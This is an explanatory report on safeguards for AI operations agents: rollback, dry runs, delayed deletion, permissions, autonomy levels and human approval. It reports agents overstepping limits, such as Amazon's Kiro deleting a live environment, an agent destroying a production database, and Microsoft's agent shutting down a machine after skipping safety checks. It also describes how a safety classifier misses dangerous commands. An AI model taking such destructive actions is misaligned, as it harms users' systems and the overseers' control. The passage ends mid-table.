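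Waghmare and Sufi showed the same effect on a small scale. An agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit in three ways. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work every time. When they restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, the other person's work survived but the agent's mistake stayed in place. A merge, which compares the versions, removed only the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. The files were small and artificial, and nobody edited them during the rollback.

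For software releases, Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags and targeted fixes. A flag lets an engineer or agent switch off the faulty feature and leave the other 79 changes running. This works only if a developer put the change behind a flag beforehand, and it doesn't repair data the faulty code has already written. They also want AI to quickly write and release targeted fixes, which are new changes that correct the fault. They give no results for this, and a fix written in a hurry during an incident can fail like any other change.

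Feature flags are the better first choice for an agent, since it can switch one back on if switching it off makes things worse. An agent should be allowed to roll back a change it made ten minutes ago, but a rollback that would remove other people's changes needs the same checks as a new release.

### Dry runs

A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. Google requires every system its agents use to support dry runs, so that the agent, safety software and human reviewers can predict an action's outcome and how much it would affect.

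A dry run can prevent damage only if someone reads it. Terraform, the tool in Grigorev's accident, has one command that lists what it would create and destroy and another that carries out the list. According to Fortune (2026), a set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what it could safely delete. A commenter in the thread that dsr12 (2026) started, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, quotes Grigorev as saying that he let Claude Code run both commands instead of reviewing the list himself. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says that he teaches Terraform and that applying changes to this project had come to feel natural.

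A dry run can also be accurate when it is made but out of date by the time the agent acts. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents at once on a live Kubernetes cluster, where a bad release had left three services on a faulty version. One agent looked for affected services and repaired them. The other was preparing a canary copy of one of those services. It read the service's version number 4.5 seconds into the run and created the canary at 6.1 seconds, and the first agent repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary was on the faulty version and would have received customers' traffic at the next release. Dry runs of both tasks would presumably have shown exactly what each agent intended to do.

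Repeating the check just before acting helps only partly. The repairing agent saw the canary in its final check but decided the canary was outside its task.

Dry runs also tend to describe the command but not its consequences. For the shop's connection edit, the report would list the new setting on each server but not the database's limit. *SENTINEL-RL* addresses this by trying each action on a simulated copy of the network to predict further failures. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how closely the copy matches the real network, and testing on the shop's two staging servers did not reveal this fault.

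### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the software marks a resource for deletion and removes it only after a waiting period, during which anyone with permission can cancel. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". After the PocketOS accident, Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

The main weakness of a waiting period before permanent deletion is that somebody has to notice the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday, a 48-hour period ends at 18:00 on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. People would notice a missing booking database within minutes, but might not miss the data behind a quarterly report for weeks. The waiting period should therefore be longer than the longest usual gap between uses of the data, and should never end during a weekend or a freeze.

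A delay also protects data only from the actions it covers. Railway's delay applies to whole volumes, so it would not help if an agent emptied every table inside one, as happened to the Supabase user in July. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* warns that retained backups all eventually expire, and a user can delete them early. AWS recommends taking a final snapshot as well.

A resource that is waiting for deletion can also confuse whoever deleted it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported to Railway that deletions weren't working, because the volume still appeared in the list. The deletions had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period, but meirelon had kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. The software should return a clear status, such as "deletion scheduled for Sunday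 at 18:00", and should not give agents any command that skips the wait.

### Pull requests

When an agent proposes its change as a pull request, a person reviews it, and there is a record of who changed what. Other software then applies the merged change, so the agent does not need permission to change production.

Reviewers see the text of the change, which may look harmless. The connection edit would appear as a single number, and a reviewer who didn't know the database's limit would approve it. Podala Narasimha adds that an agent influenced by an attacker can write a misleading summary or a subtly harmful pull request, and that only the quality of the review protects against this.

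Review quality falls as the number of changes grows. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, ten changes a day take two and a half hours and 40 take ten hours. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that engineers reviewing this many changes line by line will tire and start approving them without checking them properly. They want engineers to review designs and policies instead, and a separate AI agent to write the tests, so that it doesn't share the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code.

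Reverting a pull request restores the files but not necessarily the system they describe. If a merged change removed a database from the configuration, reverting it creates a new, empty database. A pull request that would destroy data therefore needs a tested backup of that data before anyone merges it.

Pull requests can wait for days while the production system changes. The software that applies a merged change should do a fresh dry run first, compare it with the one the reviewer saw, and stop if they differ. If a reviewer approved removing two unused servers and the new dry run shows that a database would also be removed, the change should go back to the reviewer.

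## Access rights and levels of autonomy

The grid's answers (allow, ask or refuse) have no effect until a team turns them into settings for its agent. Three settings matter, and teams often treat them as one:

- Access rights are what the agent's credentials technically let it do.
- The approval rule determines which actions need a person's consent first.
- The autonomy level determines which steps the agent may take alone, from diagnosing a fault to fixing it and trying something else if the fix fails.

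### How each setting can go wrong

Suppose the online shop has an agent for web servers that stop responding. Its credentials only let it read logs and restart web servers. If the other servers have enough spare capacity, it restarts a server without asking. Otherwise, it asks first. It may diagnose the fault and restart one server on its own, but if that doesn't help, it has to call the engineer on duty.

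Each row of the table changes one of these settings and leaves the other two as they were.

| Wrong setting | What is different | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The credentials can also delete the database | The agent sends a deletion straight to the hosting provider, which knows nothing of the shop's approval rule |
| Approval rule | The agent never has to ask | It restarts a server at peak, and the remaining servers overload |
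| Autonomy level | The agent may keep trying | It restarts one server after another for three hours while the real fault is in the database, and nobody gets a call |

In the last row, the agent stays within its access rights, and each restart is safe on its own. The harm occurs because no engineer knows about the fault for hours.

### The Kiro case at Amazon

AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, was interrupted in mainland China in December 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December as an approximate date.

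The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers would normally need a second person's approval for such a change, but they didn't need it in this case.

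Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the press that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It called the event brief but didn't say how long it lasted.

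The Financial Times also described a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company disputes only where it happened.

Amazon acknowledges that an AI tool was involved in the December incident, and both sides agree that the engineer's permissions mattered. They disagree on whether the tool's choice or the permissions count as the cause.

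If the Financial Times is right, an agent with an engineer's full rights chose a destructive remedy and no second person checked it. If Amazon is right, somebody had mistakenly given the engineer too many rights, and the agent inherited them. In both accounts, the agent could delete a live environment only because it had the engineer's rights. A team that lets agents inherit those rights therefore has to set every engineer's role correctly.

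Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't make a person equally likely to do it. An engineer may go years without using most of a role's permissions, and would rarely delete a live environment to fix a fault. In development, deleting an environment and rebuilding it from scripts is often the quickest repair, so an agent can easily choose it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it published no failure rates for work done with or without them.

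Kiro asks for approval by default, but the engineer may have turned that setting off or may have approved the deletion. The published accounts don't establish which. If the engineer approved it, the approval came from the same person who had started the agent and wanted the problem fixed.

Afterwards, AWS required peer review for production access and trained its staff. Peer review fixes the approval rule, but an agent with an engineer's access rights can still do anything the engineer can if it gets past review. The role of AI came up again in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported four severe incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week.

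### Whose identity the agent uses

Google doesn't let agents work with their developers' standing credentials because, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a single mistaken prompt could otherwise bring down the company's serving infrastructure worldwide. Each agent has its own identity and receives only the permissions it needs, when it needs them. Separate identities let Google reserve some actions for people and trace every change to the agent that made it.

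*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform on which scientists use coding agents to run large computations on shared machines. Each agent runs under the user's identity, so the facility can trace its actions to that user and limit them to what the user may do. The platform also has approval controls for actions that change something.

It is reasonable for an agent to inherit a person's access rights if that person's mistakes would do little harm to others. A scientist on a shared cluster has few rights, so an agent that inherits them can mostly harm the scientist's own jobs and files. An operations engineer's rights, however, may cover a service with millions of users.

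Letting an agent use a developer's identity is reasonable if the agent can't change anything. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page announces a version of the company's operations agent for individual cloud applications. This version uses the developer's identity and is read-only, while the full version, which can make changes, has its own identity.

### Azure SRE Agent's permissions and run modes

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems that customers run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Its settings combine access rights with approval rules.

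According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent has its own identity, and the customer chooses which resource groups that identity covers. The customer also chooses between the Reader level, which lets the agent examine resources, and the Privileged level, which lets it change them. If the agent's own rights don't cover an action, it can ask an administrator for permission to use the administrator's rights for that action, and afterwards it returns to its own.

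The approval rule is a separate setting with two run modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports what it did. Microsoft set out how the two settings interact in its documentation of March 2026:

| Type of action | Do the agent's own rights cover it? | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
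| Read | Yes | Acts | Acts |
| Read | No | Asks for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |
| Write | Yes | Asks for consent, then acts | Acts |
| Write | No | Asks for consent, then for temporary access | Asks for temporary access |

An agent can change a system without asking only if it has write access and is in Autonomous mode. An agent with Reader rights is fairly safe in either mode because it has to ask before any change. But an administrator who grants it temporary access gives it much wider rights than it normally has, as the engineer did in the Kiro case. This access is at least limited to one operation and recorded under the administrator's name.

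Review mode applies to changes in Azure's infrastructure, such as restarting a service, but not to emails or messages that the agent sends. An email to customers cannot be undone, so a team has to restrict email separately.

Microsoft's advice depends on the environment:

- Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents in staging and development, daily health checks and cost reports.
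- Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* recommends giving an agent write access to a single resource at first, to one resource group for production work, and to a whole subscription (a customer's account or a large part of it) only in development and testing.

The agent's command tool also blocks every command that deletes or removes something. This limit is useful, but the agent could still reduce a service to zero servers. Microsoft's examples of write commands include assigning roles, so an agent with the right to assign roles could widen its own access. Teams should withhold that right.

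### The gap between Microsoft's advice and its default

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but a new incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a certain type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode by default.

In March 2026, incident plans started in Review mode, and an agent-wide setting, also Review by default, capped what any plan could do. By June, Microsoft had changed the default for incident plans to Autonomous and turned the agent-wide setting into a fallback for plans without their own mode. The documentation of late October 2026 lists the same defaults but still calls Review "the default for new agents". That is true of the fallback, but it could easily mislead someone creating a plan.

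A team can follow most of Microsoft's advice and still end up with an agent that can restart production services at peak without asking. This would happen if the shop granted its agent write access to the production resource group, as recommended, and created a plan for slow pages but left it in the default Autonomous mode. To prevent this, the shop has to set the plan to Review.

Adding a rule for a particular tool may not ensure that a person approves its use. According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, an "ask" rule pauses the agent in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the software approves the request automatically. A team that writes "ask before deployments" and leaves its plan in the default Autonomous mode will never be asked. An "allow" rule skips approval even in Review mode, and any user can add one for a single conversation. A "deny" rule blocks the tool in both modes unless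 an administrator has set up an override.

In a post on the agent's design, Microsoft says it currently requires human approval for every change in production and blocks deletions. This is stricter than the default plan settings for customers.

### Google's levels of autonomy

Google combines the approval rule and the autonomy level in one scale, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the site reliability engineering (SRE) autonomy levels. SRE is Google's name for operations work.

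| Level | What the automation does | What people do | Condition for reaching the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Raises alerts | Investigate, decide and act | None |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and act | The tools exist and engineers use them |
| L2, partial | Also carries out the fix | Approve each plan | Reliable proposals and a safe way to carry them out |
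| L3, high | Also approves the fix, for specific, well-defined cases | Handle new situations and those that need several steps | High precision and reliability, with strong safety controls |
| L4, full | Plans and adjusts a series of actions until the system is stable | Nothing routinely | Able to handle complex incidents from start to finish |

Google regards the step from L2 to L3 as critical because, from L3 on, nobody approves a change before it happens. L2 is both a short stage in which engineers learn whether the safety controls work and the fallback when a safety check fails. Google's software can also move a single request from L3 to L2 if conditions look risky.

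AI Operator, the agent that responds first to Google's production alerts, works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer has to accept its proposed fix, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it carries out the fix alone. An autonomy level therefore depends on both the agent and the task, so calling something "an L3 agent" is misleading if it suggests that the level covers everything the agent does.

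After a fix, AI Operator waits for a set time to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again and chooses a new fix. If it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and passes on its findings. The paper doesn't specify how many fixes the agent may try in a minor incident before it must call an engineer. Without such a limit, an agent at L3 could act much like one at L4, as the shop's agent did when it kept restarting servers.

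Google's levels don't cover what the agent's credentials can reach. Bilal and colleagues address this by defining each level of autonomy by the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the checks it can't bypass. They add requirements that grow with the level, including evidence the agent has to collect, limits on how much it may do, a rollback plan and a record for auditors. A team could use this as a checklist, though Bilal and colleagues present it as their own synthesis and haven't tested it.

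### How Google scores its agents

Google promotes an agent to L3 or L4 for a given type of case only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against data that people have verified. It grades the data as Bronze, Silver or Gold. Simple automatic rules label the Bronze data. Software also labels the Silver data, but Google calibrates those labels against the Gold data, which human experts have checked. If Google scored agents against Bronze data alone, labeling errors would distort the results.

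Engineers produce some of the Gold data in the course of their work. When an engineer declares that an incident is under control, software suggests which fixes ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestions. Google also picks a varied sample of incidents for manual review.

Every night, Google tests its agents on recent real incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning and use of tools, while ordinary software checks the final answer. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the verified fix exactly, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone gets no credit.

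The score consists of precision and recall. Suppose an agent sees 200 incidents, proposes a fix for 120 of them and passes the other 80 to an engineer. If 108 of its proposals are right, its precision is 108/120 = 90% and its recall is 108/200 = 54%. Precision matters more for a promotion to L3. Low recall means engineers still do much of the work, but at 90% precision the agent would make a wrong change in one of every ten attempts.

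The method has some weaknesses. An engineer woken at night may accept a suggested label without checking it. The verified fix is the one people used, but another might have worked better. Because the agent only answers questions about past incidents, the test measures how often it is wrong but not how much damage its errors would do.

Google has published stronger evidence for the lower levels than for L3. Besides the controlled comparison of AI-generated hypotheses, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-built dashboards cut the time to stop the harm by about 44% for the incidents the dashboards support. They don't describe how they measured this, and people made the changes, as in the comparison. They give neither a success rate for fixes that AI Operator made alone nor the score it needed for promotion.

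### How much evidence a promotion needs

A team can work out its own threshold. If an action fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
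| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous. If the agent makes one proposal of a given type each working day, four weeks produce 20 approvals, too few to rule out a failure rate of 14%. At that pace, 300 approvals would take 60 weeks.

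Suppose the shop lets its agent make a risky change, editing settings during peak traffic, 30 times a month, and each failure takes the shop down for ten minutes and loses 100,000 requests. At a failure rate of 14%, the shop would lose 30 × 0.14 × 100,000 = 420,000 requests a month, more than twice its error budget of 173,000. At 1%, it would lose 30,000.

Choosing the actions with the best records weakens the evidence further. An action that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. If the team watches ten such actions for 20 trials each, there is a 73% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, and the team would promote that one.

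The number of trials an agent needs should depend on the harm a failure would do. For a reversible action with a small blast radius, such as restarting a web server, Microsoft's few weeks are probably enough. The calculation that gives hundreds of trials leaves out what the team already knows, such as that people have restarted these servers thousands of times. It also treats all failures alike, though a failed restart leaves the shop one server short for only a few minutes. A team could also use its engineers as the standard. If their changes of a certain type fail once in 200 attempts, the agent needs about 600 trials without a failure to show that it is no worse.

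A person may approve a bad proposal, so the team has to check what happened after the change before counting the approval as a success. A proposal that a person rejected or corrected should count as a failure. With one failure, the team needs 473 trials instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1%. Twenty restarts of one service with the same memory fault are closer to one trial than to 20, because each one tests the same judgement.

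The record is also specific to one version of the agent. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the earlier trials are only indirect evidence about the new version. Google uses its nightly tests to decide whether to release a new version. A company with few incidents can similarly save its past cases and test each new version on them before giving it the previous version's level of autonomy.

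### Why a record from staging or a quiet night doesn't carry over

The calculation assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. The shop's agent could raise the connection limit in staging 300 times without a failure, because the two servers there can never open more connections than the database accepts. The failure rate in staging is close to zero, but the same edit fails every time in production with all 40 servers at peak.

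An agent's record under light load also doesn't show that it can safely make the same change under heavy load. It could restart a cache on 300 quiet nights without trouble, and a restart at peak traffic could still overload the database behind the cache.

An agent's overall record can hide how little it has been tested under some conditions. Suppose an agent has made 300 restarts without a failure, 285 of them at night and 15 at peak hours. Together they indicate a failure rate below 1%, but the 15 at peak hours are too few to rule out a rate as high as 18%. Teams should therefore count restarts separately for each condition that could change the result.

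Separate counts take a long time to build up. To speed this up, teams can replace the time of day with a measured condition, such as "the other servers will stay below 80% of capacity after the restart", and count all trials that meet it. They can also raise the permitted load gradually, so that the agent works at 50% of peak load before 70%. Unlike successes, failures usually carry over from one setting to another, since an agent that picks the wrong server in staging can pick the wrong one in production.

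An agent can rely too much on its own record. Microsoft instructed its agent to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. Its credentials allowed the shutdown, and a person might have approved it based on the same history.

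### Benchmarks of operations agents

A team without a record of its own may turn to public benchmarks, which test agents on faults in experimental systems. The newer ones are live, meaning the agent works on a running system. *SREGym* (May 2026) tests both diagnosis and repair. Collections of recorded incidents can't test repair, because an agent can't try a fix on a recording. Earlier live benchmarks could only partly imitate real failures, because they didn't support faults deep in the system, events spread across several machines, or the noise that engineers have to ignore.

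Agents still fail many of these tests. *Incident-Arena* (October 2026) has 20 tasks that people designed to resemble real operations work, and its results show that agents have much room for improvement. It also cites ITBench-AA, a 2026 benchmark of enterprise IT tasks by IBM Research and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which frontier models scored below 50%. Models released since that result may do better.

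An agent that solved all 20 tasks in *Incident-Arena* could still have a failure rate of up to 14% on similar tasks, and the benchmark doesn't include a company's own production system. A good score is a reasonable basis for trying an agent at L1 or L2, where a wrong suggestion mainly wastes an engineer's time, but a team needs to run its own trials before allowing L3.

An overall score also combines two very different failures. An agent that can't find the fault and calls an engineer loses a few minutes, but one that deletes the wrong database causes an outage. *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026) is more useful here because it measures each stage of an incident separately. It counts how many changes the agent made, how many fell outside the affected part of the system, and how often the agent attempted something forbidden, such as reading protected secrets. These figures come from system records,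 not from another model's judgement. The benchmark also removes each fault after a while, and it doesn't credit the agent with any recovery this causes.

An agent that repairs 40% of minor incidents and safely hands over the rest could reasonably work at L3 on those incidents, but one that repairs 90% and damages something in the remaining 10% should stay at L2.

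## Human approval and emergencies

At L2 on Google's scale, the agent prepares a change and a person approves it. Approval makes the agent safer only if the person stops a good share of its bad changes. Companies have required approvals for decades, but few have measured how many bad changes approvers catch.

### How often change boards refuse

*Implementing technology change*, a study by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, covers more than a million changes that retail, wholesale and insurance firms made to production in 2019, with detailed metrics from 23 firms. The law firm A&O Shearman dates the study to 5 February 2021 in *UK Conduct Regulator Publishes Recommended Practices for Technology Change Implementation* (2021). Firms usually sent major changes, those they considered high-risk or high-impact, to a change advisory board.

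The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards refused none all year. Major changes still failed more often than others:

| Kind of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1,000,000 | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The FCA suggests that many boards work more like "flight control", keeping changes from colliding, than like a check on quality.

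That is plausible, but the refusal rate doesn't prove it. Major changes are riskier to begin with, and nobody knows how often they would have failed without the boards. An engineer who expects questions about rollback may also prepare a better rollback plan, so a board can help without refusing any changes.

The refusal rate alone doesn't show how many incidents the boards prevented. If the 68,000 major changes were 90% of those proposed, the boards refused about 7,600. Those refusals prevented about 290 incidents if the refused changes were as likely to fail as the approved ones, and 7,600 if all of them would have failed. The FCA published nothing that would narrow this range.

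Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had fewer incidents per change, as did firms that released small changes often, but these results are correlations too. The rates are best read as approximate because the FCA's totals are inconsistent. It gives 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, while 1.6% of a million is 16,000.

### Approval from outside the team

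*Accelerate* (2019), a report by the research programme DORA and Google Cloud, addresses a narrower question, whether it helps to have someone outside the team approve its changes. Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle had collected six years of data from over 31,000 professionals, and sorted respondents' organisations into low, medium, high and elite performers at delivering software.

In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. More approvals were associated with slower, larger releases, which tended to fail more often. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

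DORA's 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it first appears. DORA counts speed as part of performance, so a week's wait for approval lowers an organisation's score even if it prevents an outage. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after trouble with releases. This could hide a benefit: if organisations add boards to fragile systems and the boards bring the failure rate down to average, a survey would find no difference in failure rates.

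Outside boards exist to reduce failures, so the finding still puts the burden of proof on them. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, a log of who approved each change, and automated limits, such as a check that blocks any change raising computing costs beyond a threshold. Review by a colleague can satisfy the segregation-of-duties rules in payment-card and US federal standards, which require someone other than the author to approve a change. The person who gave an agent its task is close to being the author of the agent's change, so that person's consent shouldn't count as the second opinion, as the Kiro case also suggests.

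Both studies describe 2019, before language models had any part in operations. There seems to be no newer public study of change boards on this scale, and DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 finding. Some companies have meanwhile automated part of the decision. *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022) describes how the bank Morgan Stanley uses data from the development process to assess a change's risk and approve it automatically. Paul presented this as faster and safer, but there are no figures to check that claim against.

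### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The new data cover a much smaller kind of approval, the prompts that Claude Code originally showed its user before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users accepted 97%, and that 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

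A 97% approval rate would be fine if 97% of the commands were harmless. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

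| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For a team that wants both safeguards, a person who clicks through prompts adds little protection beyond the classifier, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

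The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own service is at stake, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. A model graded the sessions. They weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have involved different work.

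The classifier also makes mistakes. According to the earlier account, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the actions that went too far. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case the user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history with a force-push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier.

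Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026 and extended this default to every plan in a later release, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

That advice is sound, because the classifier often lacks the information it needs. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' results. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if it doesn't know enough about the environment. In the online shop's connection edit, it would see a number change from 20 to 50 but probably not the database's limit of 1,000. The experiment is a good argument for replacing routine prompts with software, but it doesn't test an engineer who knows the database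 and reviews two changes a day.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents within a week in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that a fault on 2 March showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout and led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that an outage on 5 March led to a further 6.3 million lost orders. The second incident lasted six hours and kept customers from the checkout, their account details and product prices. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* reports that a faulty code deployment caused this outage.

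The role of AI is in dispute. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting on 10 March. The original named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but someone deleted this before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

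Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that its systems had allowed a user error to do more damage than it should have.

According to Canadian Occupational Safety, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes in an internal tool and comply with automated reliability checks. According to TechRadar, the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

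The denial and the 90-day reset are compatible, because the reset depends on which system a change affects, regardless of who or what wrote it. This is also better than a rule based on whether a change was "AI-assisted", which is hard to verify and would give engineers a reason to leave the label off. Such a rule might also have missed the one incident in which Amazon admits AI played a role, because the engineer acted on the AI's advice and the AI wrote no code.

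That incident also shows the limits of human approval, since a person, not the AI tool, applied the bad advice to production. A second approver would have helped only if they had known the wiki was out of date or had checked the advice against the live system.

If DORA is right, the extra approvals will have made releases slower and larger, which is a reason to limit the approvals to 335 systems and 90 days. Amazon could learn a lot from comparing incidents before, during and after the reset, but it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

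### What makes an approval count

An approval is worth having if it meets four conditions:

1. The reviewer is awake and knows the system.
2. The reviewer sees the result of a dry run.
3. The reviewer approves one exact action.
4. The approval expires.

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened during ordinary sessions, not in the middle of the night, so a team has to limit how many approvals it asks of each person. It can measure reviewers' attention by Anthropic's method, occasionally submitting a known bad proposal that the software will never carry out. If reviewers approve most of these, their other approvals mean little. Reviewers also need the time and authority to refuse. An engineer who has promised a customer that the site will be back in five minutes is poorly placed to refuse a change.

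**Dry-run result.** A command's text may not reveal its effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. They found that an automated approver allowed less harm when it could see what a command had done in a sandbox. Human reviewers have the same problem. For the shop's connection edit, the request should show the new setting, the highest possible number of connections and the database's limit. It could read "Raise the limit on four servers; possible total 920 of 1,000" rather than "apply fix for slow pages", which gives a reviewer nothing to judge.

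Each approval should cover one exact action. It should record the command, its arguments and the identifier of the resource, and the software should refuse anything that differs. Consent to restart server 17, for example, doesn't cover server 18. The classifier's mistakes show that a request like "clean up the PR", or last week's approval of a similar action, can look like permission for nearly anything.

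This condition conflicts with the need to ask less often. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual commands, so people seem to pay more attention to plans, although some of those rejections surely come from users who wanted a different feature and hadn't spotted any danger. But a plan such as "tidy up the old databases" doesn't specify which commands are approved. A team can get most of both benefits by having the agent submit a plan that lists each command and its target, which the reviewer approves as a whole. If the agent then needs a command that isn't on the list, it has to ask again.

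**Expiry.** Conditions can change between the approval and the action, as with the drain that was safe at 16:00 but not at 19:00. An approval should last only as long as the dry run's result is likely to stay accurate, which may be ten minutes for a drain and a day for a change to a report that nobody reads at night. It should work only once, and lapse if a fresh dry run just before the action gives a different result.

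Meeting these conditions takes people's time, so a team has to decide where to spend it. A simple estimate helps:

value of an approval = chance that the proposal is bad × share of bad proposals that the reviewer stops × harm of a bad one

Suppose 1% of the agent's configuration edits are bad and each bad one costs the shop $100,000. A careful reviewer who stops 80% of the bad edits saves an average of $800 per edit reviewed. A reviewer who stops 13.6%, as the testers did, saves $136, and one who stops 5% saves $50. If a bad restart of one web server is equally likely but costs $200, even the careful reviewer saves only $1.60 per restart, less than the cost of a minute of an engineer's time. The shop should stop requiring human approval for restarts and have software check the spare capacity instead, which would also leave reviewers less tired when they review edits.

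### When waiting costs more than acting

Waiting for approval usually costs little when nothing is broken. During an outage it costs money every minute. The agent should act without approval if

chance that the action is wrong × harm if it is wrong < cost of the outage per minute × minutes until a person can act

Suppose an outage costs the shop $2,000 a minute and the on-call engineer needs 12 minutes to log in, understand the situation and act, so waiting costs $24,000. Depending on the fault, the agent can suggest rolling back the latest release or failing over, which moves the shop to a standby copy of its database. A wrong failover costs more than a wrong rollback because the standby may lack the newest orders, and someone then has to merge two sets of records.

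| | Rollback | Failover |
|---|---|---|
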